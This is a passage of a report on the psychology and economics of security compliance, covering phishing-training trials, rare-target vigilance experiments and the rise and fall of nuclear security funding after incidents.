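The psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed protection motivation theory in 1975 to explain how people respond to frightening messages, often about health. According to the theory, people judge how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to affect them. They also judge whether the recommended action works, whether they can do it and how burdensome it would be. They protect themselves when they take the threat seriously and think they can do something about it. If they feel threatened but helpless, they may deny the danger. Trials of fear messages have tested this more directly than surveys can.

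Protection motivation theory may work less well for protecting an employer's secrets than for protecting an employee's own health. *A Meta-Analysis of Studies on Protection Motivation Theory and Information Security Behaviour* (Sommestad, Karlzén and Hallberg, 2015) found that it explained behaviour better when the threat was to the person rather than to the organisation, and when the protective behaviour was voluntary. It may therefore explain less at a nuclear site, where most security rules are compulsory and the material belongs to someone else.

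Deterrence theory, which comes from criminology, holds that people break rules less when they expect punishment to be certain, severe and quick. D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta (2009), in *User Awareness of Security Countermeasures and Its Impact on Information Systems Misuse*, surveyed 269 computer users at eight companies. They found that expecting severe punishment discouraged misuse more than expecting to be caught. Criminologists usually find the reverse. One possible reason is that few office workers have seen a colleague caught, so they have little basis for judging how likely it is.

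The effect of deterrence also seems to depend on the kind of offence. *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research* (Trang and Brendel, 2019) found that deterrence predicted malicious behaviour better than other violations. This may be because someone planning to sell data has time to consider prison, while an engineer who breaks a rule at the end of the day is probably thinking about getting home.

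Neutralisation is the use of excuses to break a rule without feeling guilty. The sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza described it in 1957 to explain how young offenders could break rules they often accepted. The offenders told themselves that they had no choice, that nobody was hurt, that the victim deserved it, that their critics were hypocrites, or that they owed more to their friends than to the law. In *Neutralization* (2010), Siponen and Vance applied the idea to security policies at Finnish organisations. Employees who accepted such excuses were more willing to break the policies. Once the study accounted for these excuses, fear of punishment no longer predicted willingness to break the policies.

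Each theory points a manager towards a different remedy.

| Theory | Why the engineer uses her own email | What a manager might change |
|---|---|---|
| Protection motivation | She doubts that anyone wants to steal the drawing, or thinks the approved system cannot do the job in time | Explain who might want it, and speed up the system |
| Deterrence | She expects nobody to notice, or expects only a mild telling-off | Monitor email and enforce the penalty |
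| Neutralisation | She tells herself that the contractor needs it and no one will be harmed | Discuss these excuses in training before people need them |

She may doubt the threat, expect no punishment and have a good excuse all at once. She may also have sent the drawing because of the deadline and thought of the excuse afterwards. Researchers cannot tell which came first from a survey that measures excuses and violations at the same time.

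### What predicts compliance across studies

*Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (Cram, D'Arcy and Proudfoot, 2019) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 95 empirical papers to estimate how strongly different factors are linked to compliance with security policies. It sorts the 401 variables those papers used to explain compliance into 17 categories. Employees' own attitudes, norms and beliefs had some of the strongest links with compliance, while rewards and punishments had relatively weak ones.

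The survey findings fit the idea that culture matters more than enforcement, but the strongest one, the link between attitude and compliance, is partly a result of how the questions are worded. A typical questionnaire measures attitude by asking whether following the policy is a good idea, and measures compliance by asking whether the person intends to follow it. People who say yes to one will usually say yes to the other. A manager can learn from this that employees who favour the policy tend to intend to follow it, but not how to persuade the others to favour it.

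Norms are more informative because they concern other people. An employee who thinks her colleagues and her boss follow the rules is more likely to say that she does too. The IAEA similarly argues that staff take their beliefs from what those around them do. In its example of the exempted managers, staff would have learned from watching the boss walk past the scanner even if the posters and the policy had been excellent.

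Abandoning punishment could still be risky, despite its weak result in surveys. A survey can detect the effect of punishment only if employees differ in how much punishment they expect. If everyone at a company knows that stealing files leads to dismissal, that expectation cannot explain differences in their behaviour. Yet more people might steal files if the company dropped the penalty.

Cram and colleagues also found better compliance with general security policies than with specific ones, such as rules about anti-virus software. One reason may be that most people can sincerely say they follow the security policy, even if they would have to answer no when asked whether they updated their software last week.

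### The compliance budget

All three theories describe a person deciding about one rule, but employees deal with many rules at once. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, argue that each employee has a limited tolerance for security effort that brings no personal benefit. Every rule uses up some of this tolerance. People comply even with annoying rules until it runs out, and after that only where complying is easy or clearly worth the trouble. The idea came from interviews with 17 employees at two large companies.

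Suppose an employee will put up with 20 minutes of security work a day. Locking her screen takes 3 minutes, escorting visitors takes 5 and encrypting files takes 10, so she follows all three rules. The company then adds a 6-minute checklist, which brings the total to 24. She stops encrypting files, because that saves the most time, and keeps doing the other three tasks, which take 14 minutes. The company now has more rules and more completed checklists, but its files are less secure.

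In this example, the extra rule did harm, though it may have been useful on its own. A security department that judges each measure separately would miss this, because it would count the benefit of the checklist but not the loss of the encryption it displaced. The department can also make staff more willing to comply, for instance by explaining why a rule exists, or reduce the effort required by making rules easier to follow. A fast encryption tool would probably help more here than a reminder to encrypt.

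Conscientious staff may break a security rule when it delays their work. Some hospitals fitted computers with sensors that logged users out when they moved away, so that nobody else could read or change a patient's record. *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* (Koppel, Smith and colleagues, 2015) describes clinicians who put polystyrene cups over the sensors to stay logged in. Without the cups, a doctor moving between a patient and a screen may have to log in repeatedly, which takes time from the patient. The cups created a real security weakness, but a poster about hackers would not have stopped clinicians from using them, because the doctors' problem was the time it took to log in.

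Some employees who break security rules still take precautions of their own. For *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) interviewed 118 employees of a large multinational company. Some could not follow the official rules and still do their jobs, so they made up their own precautions. A team might, for example, protect a shared document with a password that everyone in the team knows. This is weaker than the official system but better than nothing, and the security department may not know about it. The researchers suggest that security departments should not just try to stop such practices but study them to find out which rules are unworkable. The Russian staff who switched off a radiation monitor on Thursdays took a similar precaution by keeping a less sensitive monitor running.

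The budget is a useful metaphor, though nobody has shown that people have a fixed amount of tolerance or measured it in minutes. It can also explain either outcome after the fact, because an employee who breaks a rule can be said to have run out of budget and one who follows it to have some left. The idea does make one testable prediction. If a company removes a burdensome rule from half of its departments, staff in those departments should start following the remaining rules more closely.

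### How far self-reports can be trusted

Most studies of security compliance ask people what they intend to do, because intentions are easier to measure than behaviour, but the two can differ a good deal. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) reviewed 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions, on health and other subjects. A medium-to-large change in intention led to only a small-to-medium change in behaviour. A security campaign that greatly improves what staff say they will do may therefore improve what they actually do much less.

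People also tend to give answers that their employer would approve of. Few will admit to sharing passwords, even on a form that promises confidentiality. Researchers sometimes try to get round this by describing an invented employee who breaks a rule and asking respondents how likely they would be to do the same. This makes it a little easier to answer honestly, but respondents are still only saying what they would do in an imagined situation.

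Anonymity encourages honest answers but makes them harder to check. A company that does not know who filled in a form cannot compare that person's answers with badge records or with their response to a fake phishing email, but it can still compare whole departments. International Nuclear Services sent fake phishing emails to some of its staff every month and also surveyed staff attitudes. If the departments with the best survey scores also clicked on the fewest links, the survey would deserve more trust.

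A single survey cannot show whether believing in a threat makes people follow security rules or following the rules makes them believe in the threat. People who have followed tiresome rules for years may come to believe in the threat because otherwise the effort would seem wasted to them. Surveying the same people several times would help show whether belief or behaviour changed first, but good management could still explain both.

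These surveys describe ordinary employees, and a thief can lie in his answers. In a survey of 500 people, one thief would probably say that he took security very seriously, and his answers would barely affect the average. Khripunov and Speicher suggest that sharing the results widely could deter potential insiders, but it could also help them if the report names a department where nobody challenges strangers. The IAEA allows for a full internal report and a public version without the sensitive parts, though an insider may well receive the full report.

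## What experiments show about vigilance, fear and training

Surveys leave it unclear whether belief in a threat changes behaviour. Experiments can give clearer evidence, because researchers choose which people receive a warning or lesson and compare them with people who don't. The best evidence is on how people search for rare threats, how they respond to frightening messages, and whether training stops them falling for deceptive emails.

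### Why people miss rare threats

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. In a later experiment with realistic X-rays of luggage, the miss rate was 20 per cent when half the bags held a target and 46 per cent when one bag in fifty did.

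People are even more likely to miss a particular kind of target when it almost never appears. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

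Psychologists explain this by two changes in how people search, not by worse eyesight. People want stronger evidence before they say "yes", and they give up sooner when they have found nothing.

To illustrate the first change, suppose a guard gives each picture a suspicion score. Harmless pictures average 0 and threats average 2.5, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. If he raises the alarm at any score above 1.25, he misses about 11 per cent of threats and wrongly flags about 11 per cent of harmless pictures. If he raises that threshold to 2, he misses 31 per cent of threats but flags only 2 per cent of harmless pictures.

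When one picture in a hundred contains a threat, the stricter rule cuts his total errors from about 11 per cent to under 3 per cent. That makes it sensible if the aim is to be right as often as possible, but it is a bad rule for guarding a vault, where missing a thief does far more harm than checking on a deer.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people became much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare. The average shift was 1.8 standard deviations, so the typical person looking for rare targets was more reluctant than about 96 per cent of people looking for common ones. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change reliably. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true average is probably somewhat lower.

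The shift was larger when people learned after every picture whether they had been right. This may partly explain why guards lose patience with alarms that deer keep setting off. But a guard who ignores an alarm usually gets no feedback, and Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the effect in the workplace.

Professional screeners also tend to miss more threats when threats are rare. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested people who had just learned to look for weapons in luggage. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners looked at five sets of X-rays, and banned objects were common only in the fourth. They did better on that set and stayed better on the fifth, when threats were rare again.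 Practice could explain part of the gain, since the fifth set came last.

The evidence on guards who watch alarms is much weaker. *Physical Security Operators and Cognitive Science* (Speed, Wooy and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories in which 58 people each searched 1,000 pictures for a perfect letter T among similar shapes. The last picture always contained one. In the group shown no other T, 1 of 14 people found it.

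Rarity cannot fully explain that result. Nobody found the last T in the group that had seen one in every ten pictures either, and the researchers could not explain why. The task was hard even when targets were common, since people who saw a T in half the pictures found only about half the Ts.

A second Sandia experiment used simulated alarms at the edge of an imaginary facility. The researchers wanted security professionals but could recruit only from the laboratory's general staff, and *Characterizing Human Performance* (Speed, Wheeler and colleagues, 2021) reports results from 12 people. The simulated attacks were also too easy to spot. The pattern of reluctance was roughly what the researchers expected, but results from 12 people who are not guards can't show how often guards miss intruders.

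### Planting artificial threats

Wolfe's group tried seven ways to reduce these misses, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was inserting short bursts of pictures in which targets were common, with feedback, but this also produced more false alarms.

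Airports already do something similar. Many countries require their screeners to use Threat Image Projection, software that adds an image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Screeners who spot the image learn at once that it was artificial, and screeners whose monthly results are too low need more training.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planting targets helps people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T that appeared in 10 per cent of pictures. Planting 50 extra targets among 250 ordinary pictures helped them find more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed rare. In a smaller experiment with 32 people, the share of real targets found rose from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent.

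The improvement depended on which targets the researchers planted. When people had to look for both a T and an O but every planted target was a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the target they had been seeing most, but did not inspect more of the picture. This may explain why they improved only at finding that target.

A site that always sends its mock intruder over the same fence may therefore train its guards to notice people climbing that fence, while they still miss an employee who carries something out in a bag. Mock threats need to vary and should include insiders.

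Mock intrusions also need to be frequent. Becker and colleagues planted one target for every five ordinary pictures. At a site with 100 false alarms a day, the same ratio would require 20 mock intrusions a day. People posing as intruders could not stage that many, but software could do it by inserting video clips into the guards' screens. These experiments give little reason to think that one unannounced test a month would make an intrusion feel likely to guards.

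Other remedies have mixed support. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. Becker and colleagues note that studies disagree about whether a second reader reduces the tendency to miss rare targets. This disagreement matters for the two-person rule, because a second guard who also expects to see a deer will probably miss the same intruder.

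An engineer who reviews alerts about access to sensitive files has much the same job as a guard, and experiments with email suggest that the engineer will also miss more threats when threats are rare. Sawyer and Hancock (2018) found in *Hacking The Human* that people became worse at detecting malicious emails as the emails became rarer. A filter that removes most attacks therefore makes the person behind it worse at noticing the ones that remain. The filter can still reduce the number of attacks that succeed. If it stops 95 per cent of attacks and the reviewer's miss rate doubles from 20 to 40 per cent, 90 per cent fewer attacks succeed.

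The same planting method could work for access alerts. A security team might have an authorised colleague copy a large dummy file at night, then download another in small pieces over several weeks, and see whether the reviewer asks about either. Choosing reviewers who know the system also helps. Ben-Asher and Gonzalez (2015) found, in an experiment described in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), that knowledge of the particular network improved decisions about alarms more than general expertise did.

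### Messages meant to frighten

Briefings take another approach to rare threats, trying to persuade people that an attack is likely or would be terrible. In *Fear Appeals and Information Security Behaviors*, Johnston and Warkentin (2010) tested such a message on faculty, staff and students at a university. The message described the danger of spyware, software that secretly collects information from a computer, and recommended a program to remove it.

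The message affected some people's intentions more than others'. People were more willing to install the program if they thought that it worked and that they could use it. They were also more willing if they thought other people expected them to install it. Those who saw the threat as more severe tended to have less confidence in the program and in their ability to use it. A more frightening message could therefore weaken the confidence it relies on to persuade people.

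As protection motivation theory predicts, a frightened person who can do nothing about the danger may reduce the fear instead, by deciding that the briefer is exaggerating or that spies would never bother with this office. An employee is in this position if she is told that a foreign state wants her files but not whom to call about an odd request for them.

Researchers disagree about how serious the risk of denial is. Witte and Allen (2000), in a meta-analysis of fear messages about health, found the most defensive reactions when a message combined strong fear with little reassurance that people could protect themselves. Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, pooled results from 127 papers with more than 27,000 participants and found no circumstances in which such messages backfired overall. The two findings are compatible, since a message can push some people into denial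 and still help on average.

Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear messages had a modest average benefit of 0.29 standard deviations. A person who had seen a fear message would score better than one who had not about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the messages had no effect. Messages that told people how to protect themselves worked better.

Advice on how to reduce a risk may improve security behaviour more than a warning about it. Van Bavel and colleagues (2019), in *Using protection motivation theory in the design of nudges to improve online security behavior*, ran an online experiment with 2,024 internet users in five European countries. Some saw a warning about what could go wrong, some saw advice on how to reduce the risk, and some saw both. The warning and the advice each led to more secure behaviour, but the advice helped significantly more, and adding the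 warning to it brought no further gain.

These effects may not last. Boss and colleagues (2015), in *What Do Systems Users Have to Fear?*, found only one earlier security study using this theory that had varied the fear in its messages, and none that had measured actual behaviour. They improved on this by tracking people's data backups over time, but only for a short period compared with a career. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear messages worked better for actions people take once than for actions they must repeat. A guard or technician has to stay alert for years, not just install a program once.

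### Trials of phishing training

Phishing messages trick people into revealing a password or opening a harmful file. Many companies send their staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone they fool. Because a company can do this with thousands of randomly chosen staff, the largest trials of security training have been on phishing.

In *Phishing in Organizations* (2022), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun of ETH Zurich report a 15-month exercise that sent simulated phishing emails to more than 14,000 employees of a large company. Lessons shown to employees who fell for an email did not make them more resistant to later ones, and some became more likely to be fooled. One possible reason is a false sense of security, as some employees indicated in a follow-up questionnaire that they took the lesson page as a sign that the company was protecting them. Warnings attached to suspicious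 emails did help.

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten fake phishing campaigns to over 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months. Employees who had recently completed their annual security course were no less likely to be fooled than those who had not. Employees trained through lessons that followed a mistake were fooled, on average, only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones.

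The wording of a phishing email affected how many people fell for it far more than training did. Fewer than 2 per cent of recipients fell for a message about an Outlook password, but about 31 per cent fell for one about a change to the holiday policy. A company could therefore make its training look successful by sending an email that was easier to spot the second time.

Employees who completed an interactive lesson were 19 per cent less likely to fail later, whereas those who completed several static pages were more likely to. These results don't show which kind of lesson is better, because employees chose whether to finish the lesson and most spent very little time on it. Someone who works through an interactive exercise may already be more careful with email.

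Even a real gain of 1.7 percentage points would not stop a determined attacker. If 100 employees receive the same phishing email and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of being fooled, the chance that nobody falls for it is about 1 in 38,000. If training cuts the individual risk to 8.3 per cent, that chance rises to about 1 in 5,800, so the attacker would still almost always fool someone. The money is better spent on protection that does not depend on every employee, such as a physical security key that works only on the genuine website.

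Other studies have found that training helps. Kumaraguru and colleagues (2009), in *School of Phish*, sent fake phishing emails to 515 people at Carnegie Mellon University. Those who received a lesson after being fooled were less likely to be fooled again, even 28 days later, and a second lesson helped further. The trained participants did not become less willing to click on links in genuine emails. Reinheimer and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time*, trained 409 employees of a German public office. The employees were still better at recognising phishing after four months, but not after six.

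The results may differ because people in the successful studies paid more attention. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), another large company study by Lain and colleagues, found that the benefit of this kind of training came from the regular reminder that phishing exists, not from the lesson, which few employees read. That fits the rare-target experiments, in which planted targets helped by making real ones seem more common.

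Companies that run these exercises often reply that the click rate is the wrong measure, because the main purpose is to teach people to report suspicious emails. One report can let the security team delete the message from everyone else's inbox. If each of 100 recipients has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one will. The 2022 trial supports the argument about reporting, since employees used a reporting button throughout the 15 months and reported new campaigns quickly enough to be useful.

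It is less clear that training creates the habit of reporting. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) found that employees with recent training reported fake phishing emails about four times as often as others, but the companies did not assign the training at random, so it may not explain the difference. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested training in a trial with 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company and found no significant effect on clicking or reporting. The evidence is therefore better for giving all employees an easy reporting button than for giving them more training.

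### Scenario training and the missing trial

Nuclear organisations often recommend scenario-based training, in which staff practise responding to an invented incident. This seems to prepare staff for insider threats better than a lecture does, because a guard can rehearse stopping a colleague whose badge looks wrong. David Learned Dale, who stole uranium from the North Carolina fuel plant in 1979, got past the guards by showing his driving licence, which had a blue background like the permanent employees' badges.

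In *Fortifying Nuclear Security*, Kader Ibrahim and Naz (2025) use the Dale case to argue for a "vigilance culture" built partly on scenario training. They say in their abstract that they explored its effect on how well staff detect incidents and how fast they respond. But they only reviewed literature and interviewed three experts, so their study cannot show whether the training has either effect. One of the experts also suggested varying guards' routines and replacing 12-hour shifts with 8-hour ones. A site could test the shorter shifts fairly easily by introducing them for half its guards first.

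Results from phishing experiments apply best to careless insiders, who let an attacker in by mistake. A deliberate insider is not being deceived, so a lesson on recognising deception will not stop him. He also attends the same training as everyone else and may learn from it which behaviour colleagues will report.

The findings on reporting may carry over better, because an organisation needs only one colleague to notice a thief and speak up. But people who readily report suspicious emails, at no risk to anyone, may still say nothing about a colleague, because doing so could ruin an innocent person's career or a friendship.

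No published trial appears to have randomly assigned a whole security culture programme and then counted thefts or sabotage. These crimes are too rare for such a trial, but a trial with staged incidents would be practical. A large organisation could start the programme in half its departments, wait a year, and then test every department by sending in people without badges and having employees make odd requests for restricted files.

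If staff reported 30 per cent of staged incidents in departments without the programme and 50 per cent in departments with it, about 90 incidents in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The organisation would need more if incidents in the same department tended to have the same outcome. It should also record whether managers act on each report, since Bruce Ivins's superiors failed to act.

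## Why security funding rises after incidents and then fades

Staff decide how carefully to use the protection they have, but managers and governments set the budget for it. They tend to spend more after an incident and then lose interest if nothing else happens. Complacency is one reason. Another is that much of the harm from a theft would fall on people outside the organisation, so even managers who take the threat seriously may spend too little.

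### What experts say drives and blocks change

Bunn and Harrell (2014), in *Threat Perceptions and Drivers of Change in Nuclear Security Around the World*, give the full results of the 2012 survey in which nuclear security experts named incidents as the main reason for improvements. They approached experts in all 26 countries that had nuclear weapons or enough weapons-usable material to need the highest level of protection. Experts from 16 of those countries answered, along with experts from Norway and Australia, which held smaller amounts. The 21 respondents included two Americans and three Russians, and most managed security at a nuclear site or worked for a national regulator.

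The experts rated each possible cause of change from 0 (not important at all) to 4 (dominant). All but three gave incidents in other countries a 3 or a 4, and many mentioned the attacks of September 2001. The Indian expert was one of the exceptions, because India had suffered sophisticated attacks before then. Incidents at home ranked next, though opinions varied more. Experts from the United States, Pakistan, India and China called them dominant, while those from Germany, France, Japan and Kazakhstan said they had played no part. Security reviews at nuclear sites and IAEA recommendations ranked after these. Treaties mattered less, probably because they contain few specific requirements.

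The biggest obstacle to change was operators' concern about the cost and disruption of new measures, followed by complicated decision-making. The experts disagreed about complacency, the belief that existing security was sufficient. Those from Pakistan, Canada and Germany said it had been a dominant obstacle, while those from six other countries, including the United States and Belgium, said it had been no obstacle. The second group may have underrated complacency, because an expert who shares that belief will probably think it is true.

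Most of these answers are one person's opinion of a whole country. The two American experts usually agreed, but on a few questions their ratings were almost as far apart as the scale allowed. Bunn and Harrell also think experts from countries that had made progress were more likely to reply. The survey is therefore better evidence about the general pattern than about any one country.

It also took place while spending was still high. Of the experts who could estimate costs, more than two-thirds said recent changes had raised the cost of nuclear security by at least 20 per cent, and none reported a fall.

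### Long stability broken by shocks

Bunn (2018), in *Cultures of nuclear security*, calls the history of nuclear security a "punctuated equilibrium", meaning long periods of little change interrupted by short bursts of change. Most of the time, regulators think the existing rules are good enough. They may loosen them as complacency grows and companies ask to cut costs. Then a major incident convinces them that the rules are inadequate. Most governments pay little attention to the subject, so they usually leave it to a few officials inside the regulator, where one determined person can make a large difference.

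In 1965 a company called NUMEC had lost a large amount of highly enriched uranium. The United States introduced accounting rules a year later, but it had no security rules for privately owned nuclear material until 1969. It toughened them in 1973, the year after gunmen attacked the Munich Olympics. After September 2001 the Department of Energy raised its requirements twice, then withdrew some of them because costs were rising so fast. On a smaller scale, Y-12 left a camera broken for six months but repaired it soon after protesters walked past it.

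The dates fit the theory but don't prove it, because those decades had so many alarming events that almost any new rule would have followed one. The 1969 rules also came two years after an official report warned of nuclear terrorism, so an expert warning may have mattered as much as the lost uranium. The withdrawal of requirements after 2001 is stronger evidence for the theory's claim that funding fades, because Bunn attributes it directly to cost.

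The same shock can have different effects in different countries. Bunn compares Canada and Belgium, two stable, bilingual NATO members that had modest nuclear industries and weak security rules before the September 2001 attacks. Canada then adopted a fairly high-security approach, while Belgium made very modest changes and resisted American pressure to do more. Bunn suggests four reasons for the difference.

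- Leadership: the new head of Canada's regulator, Linda Keen, came from outside the nuclear industry and insisted on major improvements. Her head of physical protection led a team that reviewed every facility. Nobody in Belgium gave security the same attention.
- Institutions: Canada had set up its regulator in 2000 with a mandate to be tougher, so its officials had little reason to defend past decisions. Belgium's regulator had begun work only ten days before the attacks and was still deciding how to regulate.
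- Outside pressure: many Canadians died in the attacks, and Canadian campaign groups made nuclear security a major issue. Belgium faced pressure from Washington but little at home.
- National attitudes: Belgians were much less comfortable with armed guards.

Two countries are too few to show which of the four explanations mattered most, and Bunn calls his account preliminary. The survey answers add a complication, because the Canadian expert reported complacency as a dominant obstacle and the Belgian expert reported none. This may be because people notice complacency most when they are trying to change something.

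Belgium tightened its rules on insiders after the sabotage of its Doel-4 reactor, Bunn reports in *Next steps to prevent nuclear and radiological terrorism* (2017).

Bunn argues that realistic tests can work as "artificial incidents", prompting change without the harm of a real incident. But companies may try to get rid of tests when attention fades. In the early 1980s, American industry persuaded the government to cancel an independent testing programme, and the government brought it back only after an outcry.

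### The budget record

Nuclear sites keep most of their security arrangements secret, so the clearest record of security spending is the US budget for helping other countries protect their nuclear material. This spending grew after September 2001 and again during President Obama's first term. According to Bunn and colleagues, funding for the Energy Department's programmes to prevent nuclear theft peaked at $824 million in fiscal year 2012. It then fell every year until 2016, when Congress added money. The decline began while the series of nuclear security summits, held from 2010 to 2016, was still under way.

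In its last budget, the Obama administration proposed a two-thirds cut to the programme most responsible for security upgrades abroad. The Trump administration then proposed cutting it by a further 30 per cent, according to Bunn. By 2019, funding for the theft-prevention programmes was at its lowest since the mid-1990s.

Some of this decline was reasonable. Bunn and colleagues say that much of it happened because projects were finished or other countries refused to take part in new ones. More than half of the countries that had ever held plutonium or highly enriched uranium had got rid of it, so they no longer had any to guard. Bunn and colleagues still argue that a more complete programme would have needed more money, partly because wealthy countries also had security weaknesses that American plans mostly ignored.

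More recent figures can't be compared directly with the $824 million because they cover a wider account, Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation, which also pays for research, arms control and emergency response. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* puts this account at $2.58 billion in fiscal 2024. Department of Energy figures show $2.40 billion for 2025, $2.37 billion for 2026 and a request for $2.39 billion for 2027. These figures aren't adjusted for inflation, so the 1 per cent increase requested for 2027 is probably a cut in real terms.

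The total also doesn't show changes within the account. The website Legis1 reports that the 2027 request would cut the underlying nonproliferation programmes by 10 per cent, from $1.88 billion to $1.69 billion. One of the main cuts would be to Global Material Security, which helps other countries protect nuclear and radioactive material. The same request would raise spending on nuclear weapons by 35 per cent, to $27.4 billion.

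The head of NNSA told senators that preventing nuclear theft supports deterrence and does not compete with it. The two aims may well be compatible, but they still share a budget. Congress can also change the amounts the administration requests. For fiscal 2026, the administration requested $2.285 billion for nonproliferation, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Congress provided about $82 million more.

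### How much should an organisation spend?

A fall in security funding is a mistake only if the protection lost is worth more than the money saved. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) presents the best-known model for working this out, which compares the cost of extra security with the loss it would prevent.

In the model, the potential loss L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that someone attempts one. If an attempt would succeed with probability v, the expected loss is v × L. Spending z on security lowers that probability from v to S(z), so the net benefit is (v − S(z)) × L − z.

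Each extra dollar spent on security reduces the risk by less than the one before. A company should keep spending until the next dollar would prevent only a dollar of expected loss. The best amount to spend is always less than the total expected loss, because spending can't prevent more than that.

Gordon and Loeb found a much lower limit for two broad families of breach function, v/(αz + 1)^β and v^(αz + 1), where α and β measure how well the spending works. For both, the best spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss, and it is often much less. *Investing in Cybersecurity* notes that mathematicians have since extended the result to many other functions.

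The limit doesn't cover every case, because it assumes that a company can buy security in small amounts that each help a little. Suppose instead that the only useful measure is a $90 million vault that would remove an expected loss of $100 million. The vault is worth buying, even though it costs 90 per cent of that loss.

In an invented example, a company holds a secret whose theft would cost it $1 billion. The chance of a successful theft is 0.5/(0.05z + 1), where z is the extra security spending in millions of dollars. With no extra spending, that chance is 50 per cent and the expected loss is $500 million.

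After the company has spent z million dollars on security, the next million reduces the expected loss by about 25/(0.05z + 1)² million. This equals one million when 0.05z + 1 is 5, so the best amount to spend is $80 million. That spending lowers the risk to 10 per cent and the expected loss from $500 million to $100 million. The total expected cost, including security, is $180 million. The security spending is 16 per cent of the original expected loss, well below the 37 per cent ceiling.

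### Disbelief and costs that fall on others

The company in this example could spend too little for two reasons. One is that its managers underestimate the threat. If they think the starting risk is 12.5 per cent, a quarter of its true size, the same calculation leads them to spend $30 million. They expect this to cut the risk to 5 per cent, but the true remaining risk is 20 per cent. The mistake costs the company itself $50 million on average, so its owners should want to correct it.

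The other reason is that the company does not pay for all the harm. Suppose the theft would cost society $16 billion, of which only $1 billion falls on the company. The best spend for society is then $380 million, which cuts the risk to 2.5 per cent. But spending that much would leave the company $225 million worse off than spending $80 million. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) likewise argues that real companies may be rational to underinvest when the costs of an attack fall on others.

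| Who decides | Starting risk they assume | Loss they count | Spending | True risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers who doubt the threat | 12.5% | $1 billion | $30 million | 20% |
| Managers who judge it correctly | 50% | $1 billion | $80 million | 10% |
| Society as a whole | 50% | $16 billion | $380 million | 2.5% |

A stronger security culture could raise the company's spending from $30 million to $80 million by giving managers an accurate view of the threat. It can't be expected to raise spending to $380 million, because managers who spend only $80 million are judging their own interests correctly. Some might spend more out of a sense of duty, but they would have to explain the extra spending to shareholders, and a competitor that spent less would have lower costs.

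Correcting disbelief is still very good value. In the example, the first extra $50 million prevents $1.6 billion of expected harm to society, while the next $300 million prevents $1.2 billion. These amounts depend on the invented breach function, but diminishing returns are common because organisations usually adopt the cheapest and most useful measures first.

Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*, extended the original model to include harm to others and showed that this raises optimal security spending by at most 37 per cent of the expected external loss. In this example, that ceiling is about $2.8 billion, but optimal spending rises by $300 million. A regulator who treated the ceiling as a target would therefore demand far too much spending.

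The calculation is more useful for separating the two problems than for setting a real budget. Gordon and Loeb wrote that they did not intend their model for public assets or catastrophic losses, where people would reasonably pay extra to avoid the risk. Bunn adds that nuclear regulators lack almost all the numbers they would need, including the chance that anyone will attempt a theft. He found little sign that they try to make this kind of estimate.

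### Making organisations pay for the wider risk

Governments can deal with external costs by requiring protection, by making organisations pay for the harm, or by paying for security themselves. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a 2024 Bank of Canada paper, compares the first two. In its model, clients cannot see how much a company spends on security, and companies spend too little. Either a legal minimum or a law that moves losses from clients to companies corrects this, though in practice the two remedies have different weaknesses.

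A legal minimum works best when it specifies a result, as a design basis threat does, rather than a level of spending. A company could waste $380 million on security and remain easy to rob. A design basis threat also stays in force during quiet years, until someone changes it. All the experts in the 2012 survey said their countries used one, and most thought theirs was comparable to the American version. But at least two of the countries said to have a comparable version had no armed guards at their nuclear sites. They relied on forces from elsewhere to arrive in time, although the attackers in American mock attacks often reach their target within a few minutes.

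Inspectors therefore need to test whether a site can stop the stated adversary, and the results depend on the conditions of the test. Before September 2001, American nuclear plants could bring in extra guards just for the day of a mock attack. According to Bunn and colleagues, the defenders still failed in about half the exercises. Regulators also depend on the industry for expertise, recruits and future jobs, which makes it harder to keep tests demanding when companies complain about the cost.

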